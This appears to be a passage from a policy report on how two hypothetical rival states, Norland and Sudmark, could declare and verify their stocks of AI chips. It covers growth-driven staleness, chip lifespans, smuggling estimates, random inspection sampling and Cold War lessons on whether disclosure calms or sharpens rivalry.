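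The five-week interval depends on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth of the stock | Too low after six months | Time until the stock has grown 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 18% | 12 weeks |
| 2 times | 29% | 7 weeks |
| 2.5 times | 37% | 5 weeks |
| 4 times | 50% | under 4 weeks |

A declaration would go out of date quickly even if AI chip sales stopped growing. Each quarter's sales are now about a fifth of the stock, so four more quarters at the same level would add over 80%. OpenAI's capacity has grown faster than that, about fourfold a year. Growth could slow, since yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep rising quickly after 2026.

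Sudmark could correct for much of this. If it knew that Norland's stock was growing between two and three times a year, it could estimate 1.8 to 2.2 million H100e after six months and 2.5 to 3.75 million after twelve. The greater danger is that the growth rate could change. According to Epoch AI's data, sales rose from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to about 530,000 a year later. A planner who expected sales to grow 2.5 times would have predicted fewer than 230,000.

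A small country's stock may also grow in jumps. Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI. One new site as big as Colossus 2 would nearly double Norland's stock.

### How long AI chips last

Few operators publish failure rates, but in 2024 Meta did so for the training of its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faulty chips or faulty chip memory interrupted training 220 times. If every interruption had permanently disabled a different chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year. The real losses were probably lower, because operators can restart or repair many faulty chips. Even at 9% a year, Norland's working stock would be only about 9% smaller than the total it had ever installed, because the average chip in a stock growing this fast is about 13 months old.

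Companies also retire working chips to make room for better ones. Epoch AI thinks a typical lifespan is between three and six years. The total capacity is similar at either end of that range, because in a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, chips over three years old provide only 6% of the capacity and chips over six years old about 0.4%.

The real share of old chips is smaller still, because sales grew so quickly in 2023. The 2022 entries in Epoch AI's data, which omit most of Google's chips for that year, total about 280,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the computing capacity sold by the end of 2025. They represent about 870,000 chips, or over 4% of the chips sold, so retirements would affect a count of chips more than a measure of capacity.

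Chip lifespans matter much more to a country that can't get many new chips. If its stock grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, chips over three years old would provide almost half of its capacity. A rival would then need to know how many of those older chips still worked.

### The dispute over depreciation

Investors have also argued about chip lifespans, because a longer expected life makes a company's current profits look higher. Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year on paper if the company expects it to last six years and $10,000 a year if it expects three.

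Many large technology companies lengthened the expected lives of their servers between 2020 and 2024, according to National Law Review. In 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate again. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 American housing collapse, believes companies actually replace this hardware every two to three years. He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, Fortune (2025) reported. The research firm Alpine Macro called such fears overstated and gave advances in software as its first reason. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they have seen them last that long.

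Fortune (2026) quotes another critic, Brightman, who also thinks chips' real lives are much shorter than the five or six years in the accounts. He counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its yearly depreciation, running costs and cost of capital. This is a sensible test for an investor, but it doesn't predict when an owner will switch the chip off. The owner has already paid for the chip, so it makes sense to keep it running as long as it earns more than it costs to run and the owner has no better use for its space and power.

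At present, old chips easily pass that lower test. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre typically needs about twice the power of its chips, so each H100 uses around 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $1,000 at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and part of Colossus 2. Even spread across every chip at both sites, the full price would be over $10,000 a year per H100e.

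Scarcity helps explain such prices. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that chip production is limiting the growth of AI computing and that new factories take years to build. Owners can also move older chips to lighter work, which SiliconANGLE says could make them last two to three times as long. For now, Sudmark should assume that most of Norland's chips stay in use for closer to six years than three. That could change if electricity became scarcer than chips. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, which would give an owner short of power a strong reason to replace working chips.

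### Counting retired and broken chips

Norland declares only chips that are installed and under power, so a chip leaves the count as soon as its operator unplugs it. This rule is simple, but the operator can plug the chip back in. Suppose Norland replaces 100,000 H100s with 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which draw the same power in total. Its declared capacity rises by only 25,000 H100e, because the new chips add 125,000 and the old ones no longer count for 100,000. The H100s may now be in a warehouse, ready to be used again when Norland finds more electricity. A separate line in the declaration for working chips in storage would show them.

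The two governments could instead keep every chip in the count until its owner proved it had been destroyed. That would stop Norland from hiding a reserve, but it would also inflate the total with chips that nobody intended to use again. The bombers stored in Arizona inflated the count under SALT in the same way. Someone would also have to document the destruction of many thousands of chips a year.

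Counting each chip in full for five years and then dropping it automatically would need less paperwork. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, this rule would remove only about 1% of it, so mistakes would hardly matter. If capacity grew 1.3-fold a year, the rule would remove about 27%, including many chips that still worked. A standard deduction of a few percent would probably account for broken chips accurately enough, without operators having to report every repair.

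If Norland sells 50,000 old H100s abroad, both countries have to record the transfer on the same date. Otherwise, the chips will appear in both declarations or in neither. A chip should stay in the declaration even after its owner has written its value down to zero, because it can still run as fast as before.

### Better software on the same chips

Software improvements make a count less informative even if it is still correct. If better models and software cut the cost of running a given level of AI ability to a third each year, as in the earlier example of Norland's copies, and its stock also grows 2.5 times, then:

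2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times as many copies of that ability after a year

A new declaration would correct Sudmark's estimate for the growth in chips but not for the threefold gain from software. Sudmark could measure part of that gain by running new open models and published software on its own chips, but it would miss any improvement that Norland's developers kept secret.

### When one side grows faster

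If two states declare their stocks on the same day, the declaration of the state that adds more chips afterwards will understate its stock by more. Suppose Norland and Sudmark each declare 1 million H100e, and then Norland's stock doubles every year while Sudmark's quadruples. After one year, Norland's declaration is 1 million H100e too low and Sudmark's is 3 million too low.

| Months since the count | Norland (H100e) | Norland's figure too low by | Sudmark (H100e) | Sudmark's figure too low by |
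|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 0% | 1.0 million | 0% |
| 6 | 1.4 million | 29% | 2.0 million | 50% |
| 12 | 2.0 million | 50% | 4.0 million | 75% |

After a year, the latest declarations still show the two countries as equal, although Sudmark has twice as much computing capacity. If the country that starts behind is growing faster, old declarations overstate the leader's advantage.

A rough calculation for the United States and China gives a similar result. Epoch AI's forecasts for 2026 are 23 million H100e from Nvidia and 880,000 from Huawei. If 72% of Nvidia's chips go to the United States, in line with the country's past share of all capacity, and all of Huawei's stay in China, the American stock would grow from the earlier territorial estimate of 14.4 million H100e to about 31 million, and the Chinese stock from 1.82 million to about 2.7 million. The ratio between them would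 rise from about 8 to over 11. By the end of 2026, year-old figures would be 54% too low for the United States and 33% too low for China. The calculation leaves out smuggled chips, Chinese imports and all other makers' chips, so the real ratio could differ considerably.

Both governments should also count their stocks on the same date. If two countries had equal stocks that doubled every nine months, and one counted six months after the other, the country that counted later would appear to have 1.6 times as much.

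### Notices of deliveries

Norland could keep its figure current by notifying Sudmark whenever its stock had grown by another 10%. At the assumed pace, it would send about ten notices a year. Under New START, notices of individual changes similarly supplemented the regular exchanges.

If Norland sent a notice whenever chips were delivered, Sudmark would hear about the chips before they were running, though the warning might be short. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by the end of the year it said it took only weeks.

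The main drawback is that the notices could reveal commercial secrets to competitors, such as when a company had switched to a new chip or was struggling to get enough chips. In a country with only one or two large buyers, a national total would reveal almost as much as their order books. Larger countries could hide individual orders more easily but would have far more to report. By April 2025, hyperscalers were installing nearly 1,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks a week, or about 180,000 H100e. At that rate, monthly totals by type of chip would be more practical than a notice for each delivery.

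### Orders and plans

A declaration could also list the chips a country had ordered and the sites it was building. Chip factories take years to expand, so much of next year's supply depends on existing orders and production capacity. This list would therefore give Sudmark earlier warning of an increase than deliveries would.

But buyers cancel orders and manufacturers miss targets. Intel planned to sell $500 million of its Gaudi AI chips in 2024 and fell short. It then aimed for 200,000 to 250,000 of a newer model in 2025, but by the middle of that year it had written off $361 million of Gaudi stock. Huawei has published a roadmap in which its chips double in performance in each of the next two generations, by 2028. Outsiders can use it to estimate how fast each chip will be, but the number of chips depends heavily on how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei can get.

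Declared plans also need completion dates. Federal Reserve staff who charted planned AI clusters found no completion year for some of the smaller ones and counted them in the total for 2030. A government could leave out dates to make a distant project look imminent. Revealing honest plans would also be risky, because a rival that knew which chips Norland was waiting for could try to buy up the supply or persuade the supplier's government to block it.

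### Electrical power

A declared figure for power goes out of date more slowly than one for computing capacity because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months and their power every year. In the newer data in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. If a declared stock grew at those rates, after six months the declaration would be 34% too low in power and 45% too low in capacity. Declaring power would therefore be a modest improvement, but Sudmark would have to convert the figure into computing capacity.

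OpenAI's figures show how that conversion changes:

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | Estimated capacity (H100e) | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | 670,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million | 890,000 |

A planner who used the 2023 conversion for the 2025 figure would have estimated 950,000 H100e, just over half the true capacity. The same error could occur at a single site if its owner replaced old chips without increasing the power supply.

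The two governments would also have to define what they meant by power. Epoch AI calculates it from the maximum rated draw of the chips, but the whole data centre, including cooling and other equipment, needs roughly twice as much. A state that switched between these definitions could double or halve its declared figure without any change to its data centres.

### Ranges in place of exact numbers

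A government that doesn't want to reveal its exact stock could declare a range. A range of 1.25 to 2.5 million H100e would stay correct for nine months if the stock started at the bottom and doubled every nine months. Norland would correct its declaration less often, and small counting errors would be less likely to cause disputes.

However, Sudmark would learn little from a range this wide, because it might be no more precise than Epoch AI's outside estimates. Sudmark's planners might also prepare for the top of the range, as they would have without a declaration.

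A narrower range with frequent updates would be more useful. Norland could publish its total every month, rounded to the nearest 100,000 H100e. Starting from a total of 1.25 million H100e, rounding could make the published figure about 4% too low, and a month's growth would add another 7% to the gap. If Norland published promptly, the figure would never be more than about 11% too low. Rounding would also hide most individual orders. Norland's companies would have to report their chips to the government every month.

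## Whether a false or incomplete declaration would be noticed

Frequent updates wouldn't help Sudmark if the numbers were wrong. Norland's government might leave chips out on purpose, or because their owners had never reported them. Sudmark would first compare the declared total with evidence it could collect without Norland's help. The comparison could expose a wildly false figure. But Norland could omit enough chips to train a leading model without contradicting the outside evidence, so Sudmark would also want to send inspectors.

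### What outsiders can compare

Producers know exactly how many chips left the factory but much less about where those chips are now. Nvidia sells mostly through companies that build its chips into servers, and these often sell to distributors. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, write that American chip companies often don't know the final destination of their products. Outsiders who rely on published figures know even less, which is why Epoch AI's sales estimates have wide uncertainty intervals.

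For Chinese chips, outsiders have to work from production. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made 2 to 3 million dies for Huawei. An Ascend 910C contains two dies, and about 75% of the chips survive packaging:

2 million dies ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000 chips

3 million dies ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 1,125,000 chips

At 0.76 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, the chips total between 570,000 and 860,000 H100e. For chips made in Chinese factories, outsiders also have to estimate how much the factories can produce, how much of that capacity goes to AI chips, and how many of the chips work.

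Customs records give dollar values for broad categories of goods, and they capture little of the illegal trade. C4ADS, an American non-profit, searched trade records and found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. American prosecutors allege that a single scheme diverted $2.5 billion of servers, nearly 200 times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Seizures are also small. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that Malaysian customs officers have linked one suspected network to seizures worth over $25 million. At the prices in the American case, $25 million would buy about 1,400 H100e.

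Satellites can show a data centre's electrical substations and cooling equipment. A site with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. In their draft treaty to halt advanced AI, Scher and colleagues judge that sites of that size are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think that fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. They base these estimates on judgement rather than tests.

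Power is also an imprecise measure of a site's computing capacity. At the ratios of the two sites compared earlier, 100 megawatts of computing equipment would provide about 48,000 H100e at Huawei's Horinger site and 118,000 at Colossus 2.

A country must have at least enough chips to run the models it serves, but this gives only a very loose minimum for its stock. If Norland's companies produced 10 trillion tokens a day for their users, they would need about a million H100s at the earlier rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but about 50,000 H100e with short prompts and a smaller model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Sudmark would also miss every chip that Norland used for research or secret work.

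### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

Smuggled chips are a practical test of outside evidence, because smugglers try to keep them out of the records that analysts use. Epoch AI's April 2026 study used two methods to estimate how many smuggled chips had reached China by the end of 2025.

The first estimate starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI used indictments and news reports to collect allegations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost nine tenths of this capacity. One is the $2.5 billion scheme in which prosecutors have charged employees of the American server maker Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Most of the allegations have not yet been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But investigators have presumably missed many shipments.

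Epoch AI reduced the alleged total of smuggled chips to allow for errors, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the diverted chips. Detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud partly influenced this assumption. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10 to 80% for the detection rate, but a note gives 10 to 60%. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100 equivalents, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

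The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. A median of 530,000 H100e at a detection rate of 25% implies that roughly 130,000 H100e of the alleged shipments were real and reached China. If that 130,000 is held fixed, a rate of 10% would give an estimate of 1.3 million, and a rate of 80% would give about 160,000.

The second estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, with yearly sales ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips each. It then added a share for buyers who bought without a reseller. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

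Combining the two estimates gave the median of 660,000 and the interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gave more weight to the first estimate, but the combined median is closer to the second because both distributions have a long upper tail, which raises the median when they are averaged. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, since some of the same chips and news reports appear in both.

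Grunewald and Fist published an earlier estimate through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Their median for 2024 alone was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year. The difference is larger in computing capacity, 103,000 H100e against 159,000, because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips were newer models. ChinaTalk's lower estimate for both years started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on the CNAS method, so the three are closer to versions of one estimate than to separate measurements.

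In the CNAS working paper, Grunewald and Fist also made a more direct check by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Some listings were probably fake, and the largest deals would not appear on such sites.

After an investigation, the technology publication The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips to China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. That is almost five times the number Epoch AI had attributed to Megaspeed. Reuters could not verify the allegation. If it is true, it would support Epoch AI's assumption that most smuggling had gone undetected.

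### The Malaysian figures

Malaysia's trade figures are often cited as a sign of smuggling. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. If all of these imports had been AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, they would amount to around 360,000 H100e.

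A surge in imports doesn't show that chips went missing, though. Companies were building large data centres in Malaysia at the time, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* mentions that buyers were hurrying to order before a new American export rule took effect. To find a mismatch, an analyst would have to subtract re-exports and installed chips from imports, and these figures include neither. Even the import figures are uncertain. Tom's Hardware puts Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia in March 2025 at $1.87 billion and TrendForce puts them at $2.40 billion, though both cite the same Taiwanese agency.

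Megaspeed's records come closer to a real mismatch. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. Sudmark would want to compare Norland's deliveries with the chips found on site in the same way. But the missing 50,000 are not proof of smuggling, and Epoch AI allows that few of them may have gone to China.

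### How large an omission would matter

Sudmark would want to notice an omission large enough for Norland to do something important in secret. A training run the size of Grok 4's is a useful benchmark. It takes about 160,000 H100s for 90 days, or fewer chips for longer. The table shows how long such a run would take using an omitted part of the stock.

| Share of the true stock omitted | Norland (1.25 million H100e) | Time for a Grok 4-sized run | United States (14.4 million H100e) | Time for a Grok 4-sized run |
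|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,500 | 3 years | 144,000 | 100 days |
| 5% | 62,500 | 8 months | 720,000 | 20 days |
| 10% | 125,000 | 4 months | 1.44 million | 10 days |
| 25% | 312,500 | 7 weeks | 3.6 million | 4 days |

Training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, so Sudmark would need to notice if Norland left out 4 or 5% of its stock. For a stock as large as America's, it would need to notice an omission of less than half a percent. These percentages shrink every year as training methods improve.

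Outside estimates are much less precise than this. If Sudmark's analysts put Norland's stock between 0.9 and 1.8 million H100e, Norland could declare 900,000 of its 1.25 million and seem honest. The undeclared 350,000 could train two models on the scale of Grok 4 at once. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing capacity smuggled into China would be enough for four such models, and the difference between the low and high ends of its interval would be enough for eight.

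For other purposes, a larger error is tolerable. If Sudmark only wanted to know whether Norland had roughly as many chips as itself or five times as many, it could accept a declaration that was off by 20%.

### A register from factory to disposal

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed public plan for checking a stock. It goes much further than Norland's declaration because it would also ban large training runs and put inspectors in data centres permanently. But two governments could adopt its system for counting chips without the ban.

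Each state would submit a register of its AI chips to an international technical body within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, the links between them, and their serial numbers where available. It would cover every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, so a small business or university with a few chips would be exempt.

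The 120 days apply to the states' own reports, and finding chips that nobody has reported could take much longer. Under the draft's timetable, authorities would deal with sites holding the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They would have two years to find the rest. Most chips are at large sites, so the register would cover most of the capacity early on.

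After that, inspectors would track each chip through a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held it. Monitoring would start at the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, and continue through packaging, testing and assembly. An owner who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, a strict version of the rule discussed earlier for retired chips.

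A recent case shows how serial numbers can help trace chips and how incomplete records limit that. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips, found in a Shanghai data centre, to a Malaysian customer who had received it in late 2025. Gigabyte, which had built the rack, said it had the necessary export permits and an agreement against resale to restricted destinations. Its records covered the first sale, but it had to ask the customer what happened next. Malaysia's trade minister asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers, so the government apparently had no complete list. Under the draft treaty, the rack would have been on Malaysia's register, and inspectors could have asked to see it.

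Inspectors can start counting chips with existing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. One visit is not enough because it only shows where the chips are that day. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar) considers visits effective but expensive, and suggests saving them for the riskiest cases.

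A cheaper method is to measure how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 200 kilometres away. But the method reveals little about chips in transit or storage. It also depends on the security of a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before a rival could trust the method.

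### Fifty-nine random checks

Sudmark's inspectors could check Norland's list without seeing all million chips, by picking serial numbers from it at random and asking Norland to show them those chips at short notice. If p is the share of listed chips that are missing, the chance that n checks reveal at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for repeated attempts.

If 5% of the chips are missing, each check has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 59 checks all find nothing wrong is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 checks have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

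| Share of listed chips missing | Missing chips out of 1 million | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of listed chips that are missing, and hardly at all on the size of the stock. Fifty-nine checks would also be enough for a list of ten million chips. If Megaspeed had listed 136,000 chips and only 86,000 were there, seven random checks would probably have been enough to reveal the shortfall.

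Inspectors have to choose chips at random from the whole list, which could mean visiting dozens of sites. They might prefer to visit five sites and check 12 chips at each, for a total of 60 checks. But if Norland had 125 sites of equal size and all the chips were missing from six of them, they would have only a 22% chance of finding the problem.

A single missing chip also wouldn't prove that Norland had lied. Operators replace faulty chips and make mistakes in their records. If 1% of the entries were wrong because of honest mistakes, 59 checks would turn up at least one error 45% of the time. The two governments would need to agree in advance how long Norland had to explain a missing chip and how many more checks would follow.

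### Chips that are not on the list

These checks test whether the chips on the list exist. They would catch a state that exaggerated its stock or had secretly moved chips elsewhere. But however many checks are made from the list, they cannot reveal chips that Norland never put on it, which are the ones Sudmark worries about most. Norland can prove that a chip exists by showing it to an inspector, but it has no similar way to prove that it has no unlisted ones.

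Sudmark can test for some omissions by taking 59 serial numbers at random from Nvidia's and Google's records of deliveries to Norland and looking for them on the list. If 5% of the delivered chips were absent from the list, Sudmark would again have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Norland would have to explain each absence, for example by showing that the chip had been sold abroad or was at a military site that the declaration excluded. This test needs the suppliers' cooperation and only covers chips they sold directly to Norland, because smuggled chips would appear in the records as sales to another country.

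The largest remaining gap is in chips from Norland's own factories. If Norland had made 400,000 of its D-2 chips and declared only 300,000, it could still pass both tests. The undeclared 100,000 would amount to only 40,000 H100e, because the D-2 is slow. China's gap could be much larger, since ChinaTalk's range for Chinese-made chips is more than 500,000 H100e wide.

Only inspectors inside the factories could reliably close this gap. The draft treaty would halt production at any plant they couldn't monitor. Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because few companies make the most advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, though they acknowledge that China has a growing supply chain of its own. Inspectors who arrived in 2027 would have to rely on production records for chips made before then.

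People are another source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Building and running a large data centre involves many people, any of whom might reveal it. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the hidden chips and how loyal they are. Finding nothing would therefore be only weak evidence that Norland had declared everything.

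### Intrusion and trade secrets

A government could reasonably refuse such checks because a rival could use the register to locate and target every important computer in the country. Scher and colleagues count this vulnerability as an advantage of gathering chips in known places, since other states could disable the chips if a government broke the treaty. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the general problem a tradeoff between transparency and security, and treat it as the main political obstacle to some agreements.

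One reply is that rivals already know where most of the largest sites are. The two governments could also keep the register confidential, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under START, when they exchanged coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. But that would keep the list only from the public, not from the rival government, which is the most likely attacker.

Norland could reduce that danger by handing over the list in sealed form. It would use a standard mathematical function to turn each chip's serial number and location, along with a secret random number, into a short code. Sudmark would receive a million codes that it couldn't read. It would pick 59, and Norland would reveal the details behind those. Sudmark could then recalculate the codes to confirm that Norland had not changed the entries after Sudmark made its pick. Sudmark would learn at most 59 locations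 per round, although repeated rounds would gradually reveal more.

Companies would object to inspections for commercial reasons, since an inspector who walks through a data centre can see which chips a developer has bought and how it cools and connects them. Counting chips is much less intrusive than checking what they do, though. Inspectors would need to read serial numbers, but they wouldn't need access to a model's weights, its training data or customers' messages. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, including commercial ones.

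That reply is less convincing for the links between chips, which the draft register includes and which developers may regard as a trade secret. Norland could leave them out, but Sudmark would then lose the figure for the largest linked group, which helps it estimate the size of a training run. If Sudmark also wanted to know whether the chips were training a forbidden model, it would need technology that isn't yet reliable. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around many of the proposed devices until researchers make substantial progress.

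Military sites are the hardest case. The draft treaty would allow more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues admit that states might think it unfair to have different rules for different sites. Norland left its military and intelligence sites out of its declaration. Even if Sudmark checked every chip on the list, it would know only what it could infer about those sites from their power lines.

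## Whether revealing an unequal balance calms or sharpens a rivalry

Suppose Norland's declaration has passed every check and Sudmark believes it. Sudmark has declared its own stock in return, and the two figures are unequal. The two governments might relax or start buying chips faster, depending largely on what each believed beforehand, how large the gap is, and whether they think a lead in AI would last. Political scientists have argued about similar disclosures since the early Cold War, and there is evidence for both outcomes.

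### Why a true count might calm

People who expect disclosure to help usually reason that rivals overestimate forces they can't see, build more as a result, and would stop if they knew the true number.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of how such building leads to more building. A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that Jervis used this idea to show how states with compatible goals can still end up competing or at war. He called this process the spiral model.

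Overestimates could drive a spiral of chip buying. Suppose Norland and Sudmark each have 1 million H100e and want only to match each other, but each overestimates the other's stock by half. Both will buy chips until they have 1.5 million. If they make the same mistake again, both will go to 2.25 million, and after four rounds each will have about 5 million. With true counts, both would have stayed at 1 million.

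This works only if both governments would be content with equality. If each insisted on having 10% more than the other, they would reach about 1.5 million each after four rounds, even with perfect information.

Jervis also argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI chips are hard to classify this way because the same chip can answer customers' questions or help to plan an attack. Sudmark therefore couldn't tell from an accurate count why Norland was buying more.

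Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states ever fight, since both sides could avoid the losses of war by agreeing on the likely result in advance. In his example, two states bargain over $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. If they agree that each has an even chance, each expects only $50 − $20 = $30 from fighting, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

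The two governments could disagree about their chances because each knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't. Sharing that information would help, but Fearon points out that states have good reasons to lie. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or deter a challenge. It may also hide its strength to avoid becoming vulnerable or spoiling a surprise attack. A declaration can therefore calm a rival only as far as the rival can check it, and random checks of a list of chips expose exaggeration much better than concealment.

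Fearon adds that war can start even when both sides agree about their relative strength, because one may misjudge how willing the other is to fight. Counting chips would not help correct that misjudgment.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American officials made two famous overestimates of Soviet forces in the 1950s. At a Moscow air show in 1955, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same few long-range bombers past foreign observers several times. American intelligence soon projected that the Soviet Union could have up to 800 heavy bombers by 1960. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force over $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, largely because it feared this buildup.

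The missile gap followed a year later. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of ICBMs as early as 1959.

| Soviet weapon | American estimate | Actual number |
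|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | Up to 800 by 1960 | Fewer than 200 in 1960 |
| ICBMs | Hundreds by 1959 | 4 in 1961 |

By 1961 the United States itself had 40 ICBMs, ten times as many as its rival.

Overestimates clearly drove American building, but correcting them did not stop it. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000 ICBMs, nearly all of them built after it learned that the missile gap did not exist. Some were already planned before then, and officials had since found other reasons for wanting them. The atomic bomb project had a similar history. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, but the project continued after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

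The bomber gap also shows that it matters who sees the true number. From 1956, photographs from American U-2 spy planes suggested that the Soviet Union had far fewer bombers than analysts had feared. Eisenhower kept the flights secret, so he could not use the pictures to reassure the public. A confidential exchange of chip counts would have the same weakness. Sudmark's president might believe Norland's figure and still face a parliament that feared the real one was much higher.

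The imbalance that reassured Washington also gave Moscow a reason to build. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were far superior. Soviet leaders already knew how few missiles they had, but the speech showed them that their bluff had failed. A year later Khrushchev was secretly putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had over 50% more ICBM silos than the United States. Historians disagree about whether Khrushchev's main aim in Cuba was to correct the imbalance or to protect the island. The Soviet retreat in that crisis may also have done more than Gilpatric's speech to drive the later build-up.

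### Why a true count might sharpen

A state that reveals its weakness may have to accept a worse settlement. In Fearon's $100 example, suppose Sudmark believes Norland would have an even chance in a war. Sudmark would then estimate Norland's expected gain from fighting at $30 and have to offer it at least that much. If Norland's declaration convinces Sudmark that the chance is only 30%, the estimate falls to $10, and Sudmark can push for a settlement worth $20 less to Norland. Disclosure has worked in the sense that the two states avoid a war, but the worse settlement gives Norland a strong reason to catch up.

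A second danger arises when the balance is changing, because a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to be generous later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, applies Fearon's theory to AI and treats this danger as greater than that of hidden strength.

Suppose Sudmark has an even chance of winning a war today but expects to have only a 20% chance in two years, because Norland's stock is growing faster. Fighting now is worth $30 to Sudmark. Fighting in two years would be worth $20 − $20 = $0, so Norland could then offer Sudmark almost nothing. Norland might promise Sudmark $40 to keep the peace, but would have little reason to honour that promise once it was stronger. Accurate declarations would not solve this problem, and could make it worse by showing Sudmark how quickly its position was weakening.

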